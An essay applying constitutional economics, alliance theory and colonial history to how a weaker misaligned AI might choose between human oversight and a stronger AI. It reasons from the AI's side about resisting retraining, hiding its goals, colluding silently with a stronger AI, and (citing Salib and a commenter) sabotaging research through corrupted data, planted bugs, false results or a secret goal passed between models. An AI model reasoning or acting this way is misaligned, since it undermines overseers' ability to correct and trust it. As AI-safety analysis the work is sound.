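The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock based a theory of constitutions on this kind of ignorance. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, describes how a self-interested person would choose a group's rules for making decisions. If only a few members have to agree, they will often make decisions that harm everyone else. If nearly all have to agree, each can hold out for more, and bargaining may never end. The person chooses the rule that minimizes the combined harm and bargaining effort. Where the group could take their property, they will want something close to unanimity. A misaligned AI would presumably want the same protection for its goals.

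Someone who can't predict which side they will be on in later disputes gains nothing by favouring a rule that helps one faction. Economists call this ignorance the veil of uncertainty. Buchanan and Tullock compare a person in this position to someone discussing the rules of a game before play begins.

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls used a more famous veil, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing who they will be in it. Harsanyi thought they would choose the rules that gave the most welfare overall, and Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off. But real people know who they are, so they have to imagine not knowing, and a selfish person has little reason to do that. Buchanan and Tullock's veil relies on real ignorance and self-interest, so it could also influence a misaligned AI that has no wish to be fair.

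The argument fails when people know too much about their future positions. Buchanan and Tullock accept that members of a dominant group would never choose equal rules for economic reasons alone. They think the theory still applies to quite unequal societies, as long as people can move between groups. AIs also change rank, but mostly downwards, because other developers and their own keep releasing better models.

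A Liberty Fund essay (2013) objects that people can often work out precisely what they would gain or lose under new rules. *No Salvation through Constitutions* (2015) summarises a related criticism by the political philosopher Anthony de Jasay, that people and majorities behave no differently when writing a constitution than in ordinary politics. If so, a group strong enough to write the rules in its own favour will do that.

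### What restraint would be worth

Suppose becoming the strongest AI is worth 100 to an AI, falling under another AI's control is worth 0, and lasting restraint on all AIs is worth 20. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and has a chance *p* of becoming the strongest without restraint, its expected value without restraint is 100*p*. It therefore prefers restraint if *p* is below 0.2.

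An AI that gets less and less from extra resources will accept restraint more readily. If value rises with the square root of resources, winning is worth 10 and restraint about 4.47, so the AI prefers restraint if *p*, its chance of winning, is below about 0.45.

Only one AI can end up strongest, so the AIs' chances of doing so can't add up to more than 1. However many AIs there are, at most four can have a chance above 0.2, and at most two can have a chance above 0.45. If there are many AIs, nearly all of them should therefore prefer restraint, but the few that don't are also the best able to resist it.

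The example assumes that restraint leaves an AI's goals unchanged, but human oversight might change them. If there is a 50 percent chance that humans will retrain the AI, restraint is worth half as much to it, and the thresholds fall to 0.1 and about 0.22. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 15 percent chance of winning would then accept a neutral referee but reject human oversight.

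### Courts as insurance

Politicians sometimes set up courts that can overrule them. In *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (1994), the legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer argues that politicians want independent judges when they expect elections to continue and also expect to lose them, and otherwise prefer judges they can control.

Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, applies this idea to the people who write constitutions and calls it insurance. They design a court and then face an election they may lose. A strong court will get in their way if they win and protect them if they don't. They should therefore want one if

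chance of losing × cost of losing > expected harm from the court itself

The harm includes rulings that reflect the judges' own views instead of the original bargain. For a weaker AI, the corresponding harm is that humans could retrain it or shut it down. Ginsburg points out that even politicians who don't dislike risk will want this insurance if they expect to spend more time out of power than in it.

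The insurance theory predicts weaker courts where the largest party is bigger, because that party expects to govern and wants few limits on its power. A rival theory, in which small parties demand a court as a condition of signing a constitution, predicts stronger courts there because the small parties have more to fear. Ginsburg tested this on eighteen countries, using data from Eastern Europe, and found that powerful, independent courts were associated with divided or deadlocked politics. This is discouraging for weaker AIs, because it suggests that restraint depends more on the strongest party's doubts about its future than on the other parties' fear.

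Ginsburg's *Constitutional Courts in New Democracies* (2002) describes several cases from East Asia. In Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party governed for decades, the Supreme Court had struck down only about half a dozen laws. In South Korea in the 1970s, President Park Chung-hee fired judges who had voted against his position. But the 1987 constitution, which politicians negotiated as military rule ended, created a new court that regularly overturned laws. The president, the legislature and the Supreme Court each choose three of its nine judges, so none of them can fill it with allies.

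Taiwan's Kuomintang (KMT) ran a one-party state for decades. When the constitutional court tried to limit the government in the 1950s, the legislature cut the court's powers. The court became bolder after the KMT allowed opposition, and when an opposition candidate later won the presidency, it stopped the new government from halting construction of a nuclear power plant. A party that expects to lose office would want that kind of protection. But the court's most important ruling, in 1990, forced out assembly members who had held their seats since 1948 and were blocking reforms the KMT president wanted. That ruling helped a sitting leader against the old guard of his own party, which is not much like protecting a party that expects to lose office.

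The statistical evidence is also weak. The sample is only eighteen countries, and courts may be strong in divided countries simply because no party has the votes to punish the judges. Voigt's *Veilonomics* (2015) surveyed the wider theoretical, experimental and empirical work on veils, including whether thicker veils lead to more redistribution, and found the central conjectures unsatisfactory.

Still, Ramseyer's two conditions are useful for thinking about AIs. A leading AI that expects better models to keep arriving is like a governing party that expects to lose an election, so it has reason to want protection for whoever comes second. If it could prevent anyone from building a successor, it would be more like a government that can cancel the election, and it wouldn't need that protection.

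### What an AI already knows about its future

A deployed model probably knows that newer ones will overtake it. This removes most of the uncertainty, but it gives the model more reason to prefer protection. If it has only a 1 percent chance of winning, an open contest is worth 1 in the example and restraint is worth 20. Even if humans are 90 percent likely to retrain it, oversight would still be worth 2, so it should prefer human oversight to an open contest.

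A weaker AI that wants human control to last may have trouble finding anyone strong who wants the same thing. Uncertainty about who will be strongest later can produce an agreement because the strong are also unsure of their future. Once everyone knows who will win, the likely losers still want restraint, but the winner has no reason to accept it. Unlike Assadi's A AIs, the winner has no reason to fear being next.

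Unlike with political parties, the AI that ends up strongest may not exist yet. Humans and today's AIs could agree on rules for it before it can object. But it would not have agreed to those rules, so it would follow them only if it wanted to or if somebody could force it to.

An AI that expects to be retired may still be unsure whether an AI with its goals will be strongest later, and this matters if it cares about its goals more than about itself. If it thinks its developer's next model might share those goals, it has to guess both whether that will happen and whether its developer will beat the other companies.

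### Why an AI might fear its successors

An AI that builds a more capable AI can't be sure the new one will share its goals, which is much the same problem the humans who built it faced. Salib illustrates this with an AI that developers reward for making paperclips. In training it learns to bend metal, and it comes to value the bending itself. It then trains a better AI with exactly the same reward. The new AI discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. It is better at making paperclips, but the first AI has created a rival that will use metal for casting instead of bending.

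Making exact copies of itself might not help either, since copies that each want to make the most paperclips themselves are competitors.

Salib argues that an AI's response to this danger depends on whether it can improve itself, recognise the risk from a more capable AI with different goals, and align a successor so that it shares the first AI's goals. The order in which an AI gains these abilities matters because one that can improve itself but doesn't see the risk will go ahead, while one that sees the risk will wait until it knows how to avoid it.

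| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Apparent danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it has all three abilities | Low |
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves for a while, then waits | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without pausing | High |
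| Alignment first, the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the first order is by far the most likely. To recognise the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable AI could have different ones. To improve itself, it must also be an expert in AI research. Alignment is harder still, because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with particular goals. The orders that begin with alignment look dangerous, but they would be likely only if alignment were fairly easy, and then humans would probably solve it soon too.

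As part of this argument, Salib predicted in 2024 that AI progress would level off at around human ability for a time, at least if AIs got to decide. That hadn't happened by late 2026, but the prediction was about what AIs would want, and humans still decide which models to build.

An AI might also be able to improve itself while staying recognisably the same. A reader commenting on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* suggests that it could do this by choosing its own training material, much as a person chooses what to study. If this works, the AI would have less reason to fear its own growth, but it would still have reason to fear a new model that its developer trained from scratch.

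In a post addressed largely to the AIs of the near future, David Manheim argues that an AI working on more capable models is building its replacement, not improving itself. Its developer will probably discard it once the replacement is ready, and may also lose the race to another company. Manheim argues that even an AI that doesn't mind being replaced should be careful, because uncontrolled competition could be almost as bad for AIs as for humans.

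An AI may have little power to act on these arguments. Manheim concedes that a company could keep trying until a model cooperated, or punish refusals. A reader adds that an AI might expect another company's AI to do the work if it refused. The same reader says training will tend to favour AIs that believe their alignment methods are good enough, because this belief makes them more productive. Another reader replies that humans race ahead partly because they aren't sure the danger is real, and that more capable AIs should be less uncertain about it.

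One reader recalls a tabletop exercise in which several misaligned AIs, played by people, refused to build superintelligence because they didn't expect to control it. This shows that people find the reasoning natural when they imagine themselves in the AIs' position, but it is weak evidence of what real AIs would do.

Fear of successors could also turn an AI against the people in charge of it. Salib suggests that AIs might stop humans from building better models by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing false results. Such an AI would want protection from stronger AIs, but it would see its own developer as the source of the danger. It would have more reason to support a government that limited new models than a company racing to build them.

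In another comment on the post, a reader imagines an AI that hopes someone will revive it long after its developer has shut it down. It can only help a future power and hope that power returns the favour. It might prefer to bet on humans, who are familiar and sometimes sentimental, rather than on a superintelligence it knows nothing about. But in the reader's scenario, the AI plans to pass a secret goal from one model to the next until one can stop AI research.

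### Agreements before the winner is known

The gains from a bargain between rivals can shrink as they learn who is likely to win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates this with the United States and China. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive lead in AI and ends up with 10,000 units of resources, while the other gets 1. Each values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so if the odds are even, a guaranteed 100 units is as good to each side as taking its chances. Both would therefore prefer a deal that gives them 5,000 each.

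The gain from a deal is what remains after each side receives the smallest guaranteed amount it would accept:

| Chance that the United States wins | Gain from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Both sides would accept an equal split as long as neither has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning. If the United States had a 99 percent chance, it would want at least 91 percent of everything, and China would settle for about 0.01 percent.

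These gains depend heavily on how the two sides value resources. If two evenly matched AIs valued resources in strict proportion to their amount, each would find an even chance of getting everything about as good as a guaranteed half. However uncertain they were about which would end up stronger, they would have little reason to bargain unless a deal also prevented a destructive conflict.

Forethought argues that both sides should prefer an early deal even if the odds are uneven. Neither side can predict which way the odds will move, because its current estimate already reflects anything it could predict. But a move away from even odds reduces the gain from a deal by more than an equal move towards them increases it, so waiting reduces the gain on average. The stronger side may be tempted to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share now, which leaves both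 better off than waiting.

A weaker AI is in a position like China's at 99 percent, or worse. If it valued resources the same way, it would settle for a tiny share of the future. Newer models are likely to weaken its position further.

Enforcement is the main obstacle, because there is no authority above the United States and China. Forethought suggests that they could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win with a single breach and each could punish small ones. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly kept both sides vulnerable by limiting their defences against nuclear weapons. But each side must be able to see what the other is doing, and a decisive advance in AI might be easy to hide.

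They could also make short agreements and renegotiate them later. But the new terms would reflect the balance of power at that time, so each side might race to improve its position before the agreement expires. Short agreements would also be nearly useless to an AI that expects to be obsolete by then.

The two sides could also build an enforcer together, perhaps a military force controlled by AI systems that both have inspected. Historically, whoever captured such a force could have dominated everyone else. Forethought hopes that AI systems could be harder to corrupt and easier to check than human commanders. A weaker AI that couldn't check the systems itself would have to trust the stronger parties.

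Humans could enforce a bargain between AIs, whereas great powers have no third party to enforce theirs. A strong AI has reason to accept this arrangement only while it might still lose, so humans should seek its commitment before it is confident that it could defeat them.

People who bargain early may also sign away something they don't yet understand. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the country's wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became very rich. A weak AI that hadn't worked out its own goals could make the same mistake, and so could humans bargaining with AIs. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources anyone can commit, perhaps to 10 percent, and allowing later judges to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. A weaker AI might welcome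 the limit but worry about the judges, since the strongest AI might control them by then.

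## Weak states choosing between a protector and the strongest power

Weak states, which also have no enforcer above them, have often had to choose between two stronger ones. Political scientists call it balancing when a state sides with others against the strongest party, and bandwagoning when it sides with the strongest party for safety or a share of the gains.

### Western Europe's invitation to the United States

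The most hopeful precedent for a weaker AI that wants human control to last is western Europe after the Second World War. The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad argued in *Empire by Invitation?* (1986) that American influence there grew between 1945 and 1952 largely because European governments asked for it. By "empire" he meant only a hierarchy with one state far stronger than the rest. The Soviet Union also had a hierarchy in eastern Europe, but it relied on force against people who mostly did not want it.

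Europeans first asked the United States for money. After the United States abruptly ended its wartime aid in August 1945, Britain sent the economist John Maynard Keynes to Washington to seek a gift, but he came back with a loan of $3.75 billion. In February 1947 Britain told the Americans that it could no longer afford to support Turkey or Greece, whose government was fighting communist rebels, and the United States took over. That June, Secretary of State George Marshall suggested that Europeans draw up a joint recovery plan. Within weeks the British and French foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Georges Bidault, called a conference, and sixteen governments took part. They first put their needs at about $28 billion over four years. American officials told them to ask for less, and they eventually received about $13 billion.

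Western European governments then asked for protection. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in March the Norwegian government, afraid that Moscow was about to demand a treaty, asked what help it could expect. Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence pact that month, but they knew they could not stop the Soviet army alone, and Bevin, the British foreign secretary, pressed for an American guarantee. The North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, followed in April 1949. After war broke out in Korea in 1950, the Europeans wanted American soldiers in Europe as well as a promise, and they got an American supreme commander and four more divisions.

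These governments were short of money and afraid of the Soviet army. Some also feared that Germany would recover and attack again, and the non-communist parties wanted help against large communist parties at home. Lundestad thought the invitations explained why American influence met so little resistance, but not why the United States acted, since it had its own reasons.

Relying on American protection also hurt Britain. The loan obliged it to let people exchange pounds freely for dollars from July 1947, and so much money left the country that the government ended the arrangement after five weeks. But the United States could not simply give orders. Dobson and Marsh's *US Europe 1950–89* questions the word "empire" because the United States could not topple inconvenient leaders in western Europe, build client states there or decide outcomes with aid. Commentary's *Imaginary Empire* also objects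 to the wider idea of an "informal" American empire, and ridicules the suggestion that Washington's confused manoeuvres amounted to an imperial strategy.

A more serious criticism here is that only some Europeans invited the United States. More than a quarter of French voters chose the Communists in 1946, and 31 percent of Italians voted for a joint list of communists and socialists in 1948. Communists sat in both governments until May 1947, when the prime ministers dropped them with American encouragement. The United States also secretly funded their opponents in the Italian election. It did not want to remove the governments that had invited it, but humans do intend to retrain or shut down misaligned AIs, so a misaligned AI's position is closer to that of the communists than to that of the governments.

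Enrico Berlinguer, who led the Italian Communist Party, the largest in the West, told the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* in June 1976 that he felt safer inside NATO than he would in the Soviet alliance. He wanted a freer kind of communism, and the Soviet Union had crushed an attempt at one in Czechoslovakia in 1968. He preferred NATO even though the United States opposed letting his party into government. This is one of the closest Cold War parallels to a misaligned AI that wants human oversight to last because it fears something worse. But Berlinguer was speaking a few days before an election, when he needed to reassure voters.

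A weak state's invitation to a protector may also lapse. *The United States and Western Europe since 1945* (Lundestad, 2003) traces the relationship up to what its subtitle calls "transatlantic drift". The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, and western Europeans had less to fear. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which felt more exposed, joined NATO in 1999 at their own request.

### Why a strong protector might tie its own hands

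A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and enforce rules for other states. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry asked why a hegemon would limit its own power. After winning a major war, a state can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions that restrain every state, including itself. Weak states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, and institutions that bind it ease both fears. The hegemon gives up some immediate advantage, but in return other states follow it more willingly, and the rules may continue to serve it after its power has declined.

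Ikenberry compared the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and found that the last went furthest. The United States had a lot to offer, and it was a democracy that debated its policies in public, where allies could watch and lobby.

Humans have a similar reason to bind themselves if they expect AIs to keep gaining power relative to them. Commitments they make now, such as handing an AI's payment to independent trustees, might win cooperation that they could not compel later. However, the Europeans could leave, which is a protection AIs lack. The United States moved its troops out of France after France withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, whereas the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 after Hungary announced that it was leaving the Soviet alliance. If an AI announced that it was leaving human service, people would respond much more like the Soviet Union did, and they would have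 good reasons to.

David Lake's *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) measures what weaker states get from a hegemon. Lake treats the relationship as a bargain in which the stronger state provides order in return for authority over part of the weaker state's foreign or economic policy. He estimated how subordinate each country was to the United States in the second half of the twentieth century. His military measure combined the number of American troops in the country with its lack of other allies, and his economic measure used its exchange-rate policy and its dependence on American trade.

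Countries that were more subordinate to the United States spent a smaller share of their income on defence and were more open to trade. In return, they were more likely to join wars the United States led, and they gave up some of their freedom. How much they had given up became clear when American troops invaded the Dominican Republic in 1965, Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989.

These are correlations, and countries that already felt safe may have had other reasons to spend little on their armies. But the saving makes protection attractive. An AI that could rely on human protection would have less need to make hidden copies of itself or stockpile computing power against its rivals. A misaligned AI would still have to hide its goals from its protector, so it would save less than Belgium did.

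### Balancing against the greater threat

Western Europe is an odd case of balancing, because during the Cold War it sided with the strongest state in the world against the second strongest. Walt explained such choices in *The origins of alliances* (1987) by arguing that states balance against threats and not simply against power. How threatening a state is depends on its total power, its nearness, its ability to attack and how aggressive it seems. The United States was more powerful than the Soviet Union, but it was an ocean away and did not seek European territory.

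Walt tested the theory on 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, which involved 86 decisions by governments. Balancing was far more common than bandwagoning, and the states that did bandwagon were mostly weak and isolated. Offers of economic or military aid had little effect by themselves on which side a state chose.

The most capable AI may therefore not be the one a weaker AI should fear most. A highly capable AI with no use for the weaker AI's computers could be less of a threat than a moderately capable one that wants to run on them. The theory also gives a weaker AI reason to see humans as a threat, because if it reads their published plans for misaligned AIs, it will find nothing reassuring about their intentions.

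Walt expected a state to bandwagon if it was too weak to affect the result, close to the threat and without an ally that could reach it in time. The Persian invasion of Greece in 480 BCE illustrates all three conditions. Thessaly, in the north, lay in the path of the Persian army. According to the Greek historian Herodotus, the Thessalians offered to fight if the other Greeks helped them hold the mountain pass at Tempe, and warned that they would otherwise come to terms with Persia. About 10,000 soldiers arrived, decided they could not hold the position and left. The Thessalians then joined the Persians and served them well. The monument to the victory over Persia lists only 31 of the several hundred Greek states.

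A weaker AI could be in Thessaly's position if the strongest AI supervised its work or ran in the same data centre. Humans can run the weaker AI on separate computers and let it report threats through a channel that the strongest AI cannot read or block. They can also give it work, such as monitoring, in which its report would make a difference, so that it has a reason to think its choice matters.

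A small state may also side with one enemy against a worse one, which the political scientist Steven David calls omnibalancing. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) summarises his argument that insecure leaders in poor countries often appease a hostile great power so they can deal with whatever is most likely to overthrow them, which may be a rival at home. David's examples include Egypt's turn towards the United States and Ethiopia's towards the Soviet Union in the 1970s. A weaker misaligned AI would do much the same if it accepted human oversight, which it dislikes, to survive the strongest AI. It would have the same reason to appease the strongest AI if it thought humans were about to delete it.

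### Joining for profit

Schweller argues that Walt found so little bandwagoning because his study looked only at states under threat. A state can join the winning side for gain without feeling threatened. Italy declared war on France in 1940 to gain territory, not to be safe from Germany. The Soviet Union also wanted territory when it attacked Japan in August 1945, and it was not afraid of Japan.

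According to Schweller, what a state does depends on how much it would sacrifice to gain more (*x*) and how much it would sacrifice to keep what it has (*y*). The state is satisfied and wants to preserve the present order if *x* − *y* is negative, and wants to change that order if *x* − *y* is positive. Schweller names four types of state after animals, and AIs could fall into the same types.

| Type | What it will pay for | Usual behaviour | AI in a similar position |
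|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Much to keep what it has, little to gain more | Balances, or leaves the work to others | One with secure property |
| Lamb | Little for either | Gives way, keeps its distance or follows the likely winner | A weak one with modest goals |
| Jackal | More to gain than to keep, up to a limit | Joins an aggressor for a share | One that owns nothing and wants a share of the future |
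| Wolf | Almost anything to gain more | Attacks | One trying to take over |

This is bad for humans, because a misaligned AI in 2026 has no property and looks more like a jackal than a lion. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would raise *y* and might turn some jackals into lions. But an AI may already have a large *y* if it counts its present goals as a possession and wants to protect them more than almost anything else. It would then resist whoever seemed more likely to change those goals, which could be the humans.

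Aggressors have offered money and land to states that sided with them. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and land at the mouth of the Scheldt, and he paid subsidies to many of the German princes who had earlier opposed him. In 1806 Napoleon enlarged Bavaria, Baden, Hesse-Darmstadt and Württemberg at the expense of tiny neighbouring states, and the four enlarged states willingly took his side. After defeating Russia at Friedland in 1807, he offered Tsar Alexander I new territory in exchange for an alliance against Britain, and Alexander accepted.

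In all these cases the aggressor rewarded its partners mostly with other people's land. A possible explanation comes from Wang's (2025) economic model, in which a superpower may ally with strong but poor countries to rob rich but weak ones. Humans own nearly everything, so if they became weak they would be natural victims, and capable AIs without property would be natural partners for anyone who wanted to rob them.

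An aggressor that expects to win anyway does not need help from weaker states hoping to share the spoils, and may reward them only to keep them out of the opposing coalition. Schweller describes Hitler's gifts to Hungary, Bulgaria and others this way. The strongest AI could offer a weaker one less for its silence than for its active support, and the weaker one might agree to silence more readily, since humans may never discover the deal.

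Other states wait until the result is clear. Turkey declared war on Germany and Japan on 23 February 1945, too late to affect the outcome but a week before the deadline for countries that wanted to help found the United Nations. If most weaker AIs behave like Turkey, the contest between humans and the strongest AI will be decided before they choose a side.

The historian Paul Schroeder objected in the 1990s to both halves of the debate. He found that in Europe from 1648 to 1945, most states facing a dangerous power tried something other than balancing if they could. Many hid, by declaring neutrality or hoping the danger would pass. Small states in particular often bandwagoned, but every major continental power was also on Napoleon's side at some point. Others tried to remove the source of the conflict through shared rules, as the great powers did for a time after 1815.

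Schweller concludes that the coalition that defeated Napoleon would never have formed if he had not attacked his own allies and neutral countries. Prussia, Austria, Spain and Russia had all tried to live with him, but he kept making that impossible. A more patient conqueror might have kept them as partners. So weaker AIs may turn to humans only if the strongest AI makes a similar mistake and reveals too early how it treats its allies.

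### How often balancing has worked

Most of this evidence comes from modern Europe, where no state ever conquered all the others. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests the theory elsewhere, using eight case studies. They run from the Assyrian Empire of 900 to 600 BCE to East Asia between 1300 and 1900, and include ancient India, Greece, Rome and China as well as the Americas before and after Columbus. Many of these systems ended up under one dominant power for long periods, which should not have happened if threatened states reliably balanced and succeeded.

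The book also counts how many decades various state systems spent with one, two or several leading powers. According to a student's review, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), it finds that balancing happened about half the time. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) reports that a longer review of four books reached a similar conclusion, that the evidence refutes the stronger versions of the theory.

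Qi's *Balancing in Ancient China* asks why the Warring States united successfully against two rising powers, the kingdoms of Wei and Qi, but failed against a third, Qin. According to traditional histories, part of the answer is that Qin befriended distant states while it attacked near ones, and bribed ministers of the kingdom of Qi, on the far coast, to keep it out of the fighting. Qi stayed out for decades while Qin conquered the other five states one at a time. Qi surrendered in 221 BCE, when it had no one left to ally with.

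Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing fails. Each state wants the others to do the fighting, and the strongest power can buy off its opponents one at a time. States also disagree about which power is the danger, and when several are trying to dominate, weakening one may help another. Likewise, a weaker AI that helped humans defeat the most capable AI might make it easier for the second most capable to dominate, perhaps one from another company.

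How well a conqueror can use what it takes also matters, because an empire that quickly turns captured land and people into taxes and soldiers finds each victory easier than the last. Ancient empires needed years to do this and often failed. An AI that seized a data centre could run copies of itself there the same day. In this respect, AIs are probably closer to Qin than to modern Europe, where conquered nations rebelled and occupation was expensive.

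An outsider can sometimes stop one power from dominating the others without being very large. The economists Levine and Modica argue that a single power rules for a smaller share of the time where outsiders have more influence. England, as an outsider to continental Europe, had about 8 percent of the continent's population and always backed the weaker side there, while Mongolia, as an outsider to China, had less than half a percent of China's population. Humans might protect weaker AIs as England protected weaker states, by consistently backing the losing side, even after AIs had become more powerful than humans. But England could do this because the sea kept continental armies away.

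### What decided the choice, and whether it carries over to AIs

Distance made the United States an attractive protector. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) studied five centuries of alliances and found that European states often united against a dominant land power but much less often against the leading sea power. They were more likely to ally with the sea power than against it. According to Levy and Thompson, sea powers mainly want access to markets, whereas land powers want territory.

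An ocean can separate a weak state from its protector, but a weaker AI has no such distance from humans. They own the computers it runs on, read what it writes and can change its weights. Its best protection from them is that people still cannot reliably identify a model's goals. Better tools for identifying goals would help humans catch the strongest AI, but would also make humans a greater threat to the weaker one.

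American aims were limited too. The United States wanted military bases, open trade and governments without communists, and it left most other matters to the Europeans. Humans have much broader aims for a misaligned AI, because they want to change the AI itself. If they promised to store such an AI instead of retraining it, their aims would be a little closer to America's in Europe.

The United States was both Western Europe's protector and the strongest state in the world. In 1945 it had around half of the world's industrial output, and until 1949 it alone had nuclear weapons. By siding with it, Western Europeans could protect themselves from the nearest threat and join the likely winner, so their choice was fairly easy. Their choice shows that weak states will accept a powerful protector, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would stand with a protector weaker than the threat.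 As long as humans can shut down every AI, a weaker AI's choice is similarly easy, except that its human protectors are close by and want to change it. If the strongest AI becomes more powerful than humans, the better comparisons are the Greeks facing Persia and the Chinese kingdoms facing Qin. The Greeks who resisted won, but most Greek states did not join them.

The Europeans wanted the North Atlantic Treaty to commit every member to war automatically if one was attacked. The American Senate would not accept this, so each member promises only to take "such action as it deems necessary". The American soldiers in Germany were therefore important in making the promise credible. An invasion would have killed thousands of Americans, and no president could have ignored that.

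Humans have a similar stake in a weaker AI's safety, because an attack on its data centre is also an attack on human property. But the strongest AI might take over the weaker one by altering its training data or instructions, without damaging anything people would notice. Companies also have a financial reason to favour their newest model, so a weaker AI should judge people by how they have acted when restraining a model cost them money, and give little weight to their promises.

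The last influence was what the other side offered. Stalin had little that western European governments wanted, and they had seen from the takeover in Prague what could happen to parties that shared power with communists. Louis XIV and Napoleon offered more and delivered it promptly. A weaker AI would therefore want to know whether the strongest AI promptly delivers what it offers and how it has treated earlier partners. In Europe, such a record built up publicly over years. If an AI takeover lasted only weeks, the weaker AIs might have no such record until after they had chosen.

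### What became of the junior partners

A state that joins a stronger one is betting that it will be treated well after the victory. The following cases were hand-picked, so they cannot be used to estimate the odds of good treatment, but they show how widely the results differ.

| Junior partner | Joined | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Venice | France, 1499 | France, Spain and Austria agreed in 1508 to divide its lands |
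| Bavaria | France, 1805 | Gained land, changed sides in 1813 and remained a kingdom |
| Russia | France, 1807 | Gained Finland, but France invaded in 1812 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Soviet Union, 1939 | Accepted Soviet bases and lost their independence in 1940 |
| Soviet Union | Germany, 1939 | Gained half of Poland, but Germany invaded in 1941 |
| Finland | Soviet Union, 1948 | Kept its independence and its elected governments |

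Schweller quotes Machiavelli's judgment that Venice made the French king master of two-thirds of Italy to gain a few cities in Lombardy. A weaker AI could likewise give a stronger one far more power by trading it a security hole for some computing time.

The weaker partners that did well could still turn to another power. Bavaria abandoned Napoleon when Austria and Russia were strong enough to take it in as an ally. Finland bordered neutral Sweden, and Stalin had reason to fear that crushing the Finns would lead Sweden to side with the United States. The Baltic states had no such protection, and Soviet troops occupied all three within days of the fall of Paris in June 1940, when no other power could effectively object.

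By this reasoning, a weaker AI that helps the strongest one win stays safe after the victory only if some other power survives. It would have a similar worry about helping humans, but humans are divided among competing governments and companies, so they would not become a single master by beating one AI. But they might all want misaligned AIs gone. A weaker ally does not always need a third power to stay safe, since the United States kept its western European allies and did not absorb them even after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The restraint Ikenberry describes probably explains a good deal of this, as does how little the Americans would have gained from ruling them.

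An invited protector can become a master too. In 201 and 200 BCE, Rhodes, Pergamum and other Greek states asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon. Rome was powerful, but it lay across the sea and had shown little wish to govern Greece. Kaufman and colleagues explain that such a choice is reasonable but dangerous, because siding with a stronger, more distant power against a nearer one may remove the only rival able to check that power. Rome defeated Philip in 197, declared the Greeks free and took its army home in 194, but it kept returning. It abolished the Macedonian monarchy in 168, punished Rhodes for trying to make peace between Rome and Macedon, and destroyed Corinth in 146. The last king of Pergamum, which had been Rome's most faithful ally in the region, left his kingdom to Rome in his will in 133.

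## Minorities that preferred imperial rule to rule by their neighbours

A weaker AI is already under human control, unlike Pergamum and post-war western Europe, which invited in a protector that did not yet rule them. The AI can only want that control to continue or to end. Many minorities in the European empires were in the same position as independence approached, and some had come to prefer a distant ruler they never chose to the neighbours who would probably replace it.

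### Three Tswana rulers in London

In September 1895 three Tswana rulers from what is now Botswana arrived in England to ask the British to go on governing them. They were Khama III of the Bangwato, Sebele of the Bakwena and Bathoen of the Bangwaketse. The British government was about to hand their territory to the British South Africa Company, which had its own armed forces and was led by the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes.

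According to DACB, a biographical dictionary of African Christians, Khama had sought British protection since the mid-1870s because he feared Afrikaner expansion from the neighbouring Transvaal. Britain declared a protectorate in 1885 and soon claimed far more than he had offered. *The Establishment Of The Protectorate (Part 10)*, from the newspaper Mmegi's history of Botswana, quotes Britain's claim to "unfettered and unlimited power to legislate" for the people there. It also describes the armed police Britain stationed nearby to watch the southern rulers. In practice, Britain spent little on the territory and mostly let the rulers govern.

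The Company was closer and wanted land. *Khama and Jameson* (Parsons, 1997) describes how it treated an ally. In 1893 Khama's troops helped defeat the neighbouring Ndebele kingdom and then went home. Rhodes called this desertion and denounced Khama as a coward in front of his own people. Soon Rhodes was rumoured to be asking how many men it would take to seize Khama's country. The British government promised Rhodes the protectorate anyway. Its high commissioner in South Africa, Henry Loch, protested that it would be a breach of faith to hand a faithful ally to a company that lived on what it could get out of the country.

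Khama and 135 others sent a petition to London, but a British official who favoured Rhodes held it up for a month. So the three rulers took their case to Joseph Chamberlain, the new colonial secretary, in person. They told him the Company would sell their land and fill the country with liquor shops. They also pointed to the Mashona and the Ndebele, who already lived under Company rule, and said "we see that these people do not like their rulers". Khama refused to rely on spoken assurances from Rhodes, because they would be worth nothing once the men who gave them died or left office. A weaker AI could judge the strongest one in the same way.

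Chamberlain then went on holiday for six weeks, and the rulers toured Britain, speaking first in chapels and later at civic receptions. Khama had banned alcohol in his country, which made him a hero to the religious voters Chamberlain had alienated and wanted back. On 6 November Chamberlain gave each ruler a reserve under direct British protection. In return they gave up a strip of land along the Transvaal border for a railway, which they insisted on ceding to the British government rather than the Company. Rhodes complained in a cable that it was humiliating to have been "utterly beaten".

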